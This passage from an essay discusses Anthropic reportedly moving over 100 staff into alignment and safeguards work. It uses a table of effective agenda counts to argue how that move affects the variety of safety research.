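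### A hundred more safety researchers

Safety budgets can grow substantially without adding a new research agenda. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other projects. *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026), citing TechCrunch, lists the new work as alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) fairly counted the transfer among several sacrifices by the company, since these employees would otherwise have been making its models more capable.

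The move's effect on variety depends on what the newcomers work on. Suppose 100 people join a lab that has 200 safety researchers on four agendas, in groups of 80, 60, 40 and 20, and all four agendas assume that future AI will be a scaled-up language model.

| Where the 100 go | Effective number by agenda | Effective number by assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Before they arrive | 3.3 | 1 |
| To all four agendas in proportion | 3.3 | 1 |
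| 60 to the largest and 40 to the second largest | 2.8 | 1 |
| 15 to a new agenda that rejects the assumption, the rest in proportion | 3.7 | 1.1 |

In the third row, the lab has 50% more safety researchers but less variety than before. This is also the most natural outcome, because the biggest agendas have the most managers, the clearest tasks and the most use for people who know how to train language models. If the most urgent problem is that current safeguards are understaffed, it may even be the best outcome, because 40 more people working on monitoring could prevent a disaster next year.

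The newcomers could still broaden the research in ways the table doesn't show. Someone who has spent years on pretraining may know about oddities that no safety researcher has thought to investigate. March's simulation suggests that the lab will learn from such people only while they still think differently from their new colleagues. That period could be short if managers put them straight onto existing projects. Anthropic could give some of them a few months and a fixed amount of computation to investigate whatever bothered them most in their old jobs, and compare their results with those of newcomers who joined established teams.
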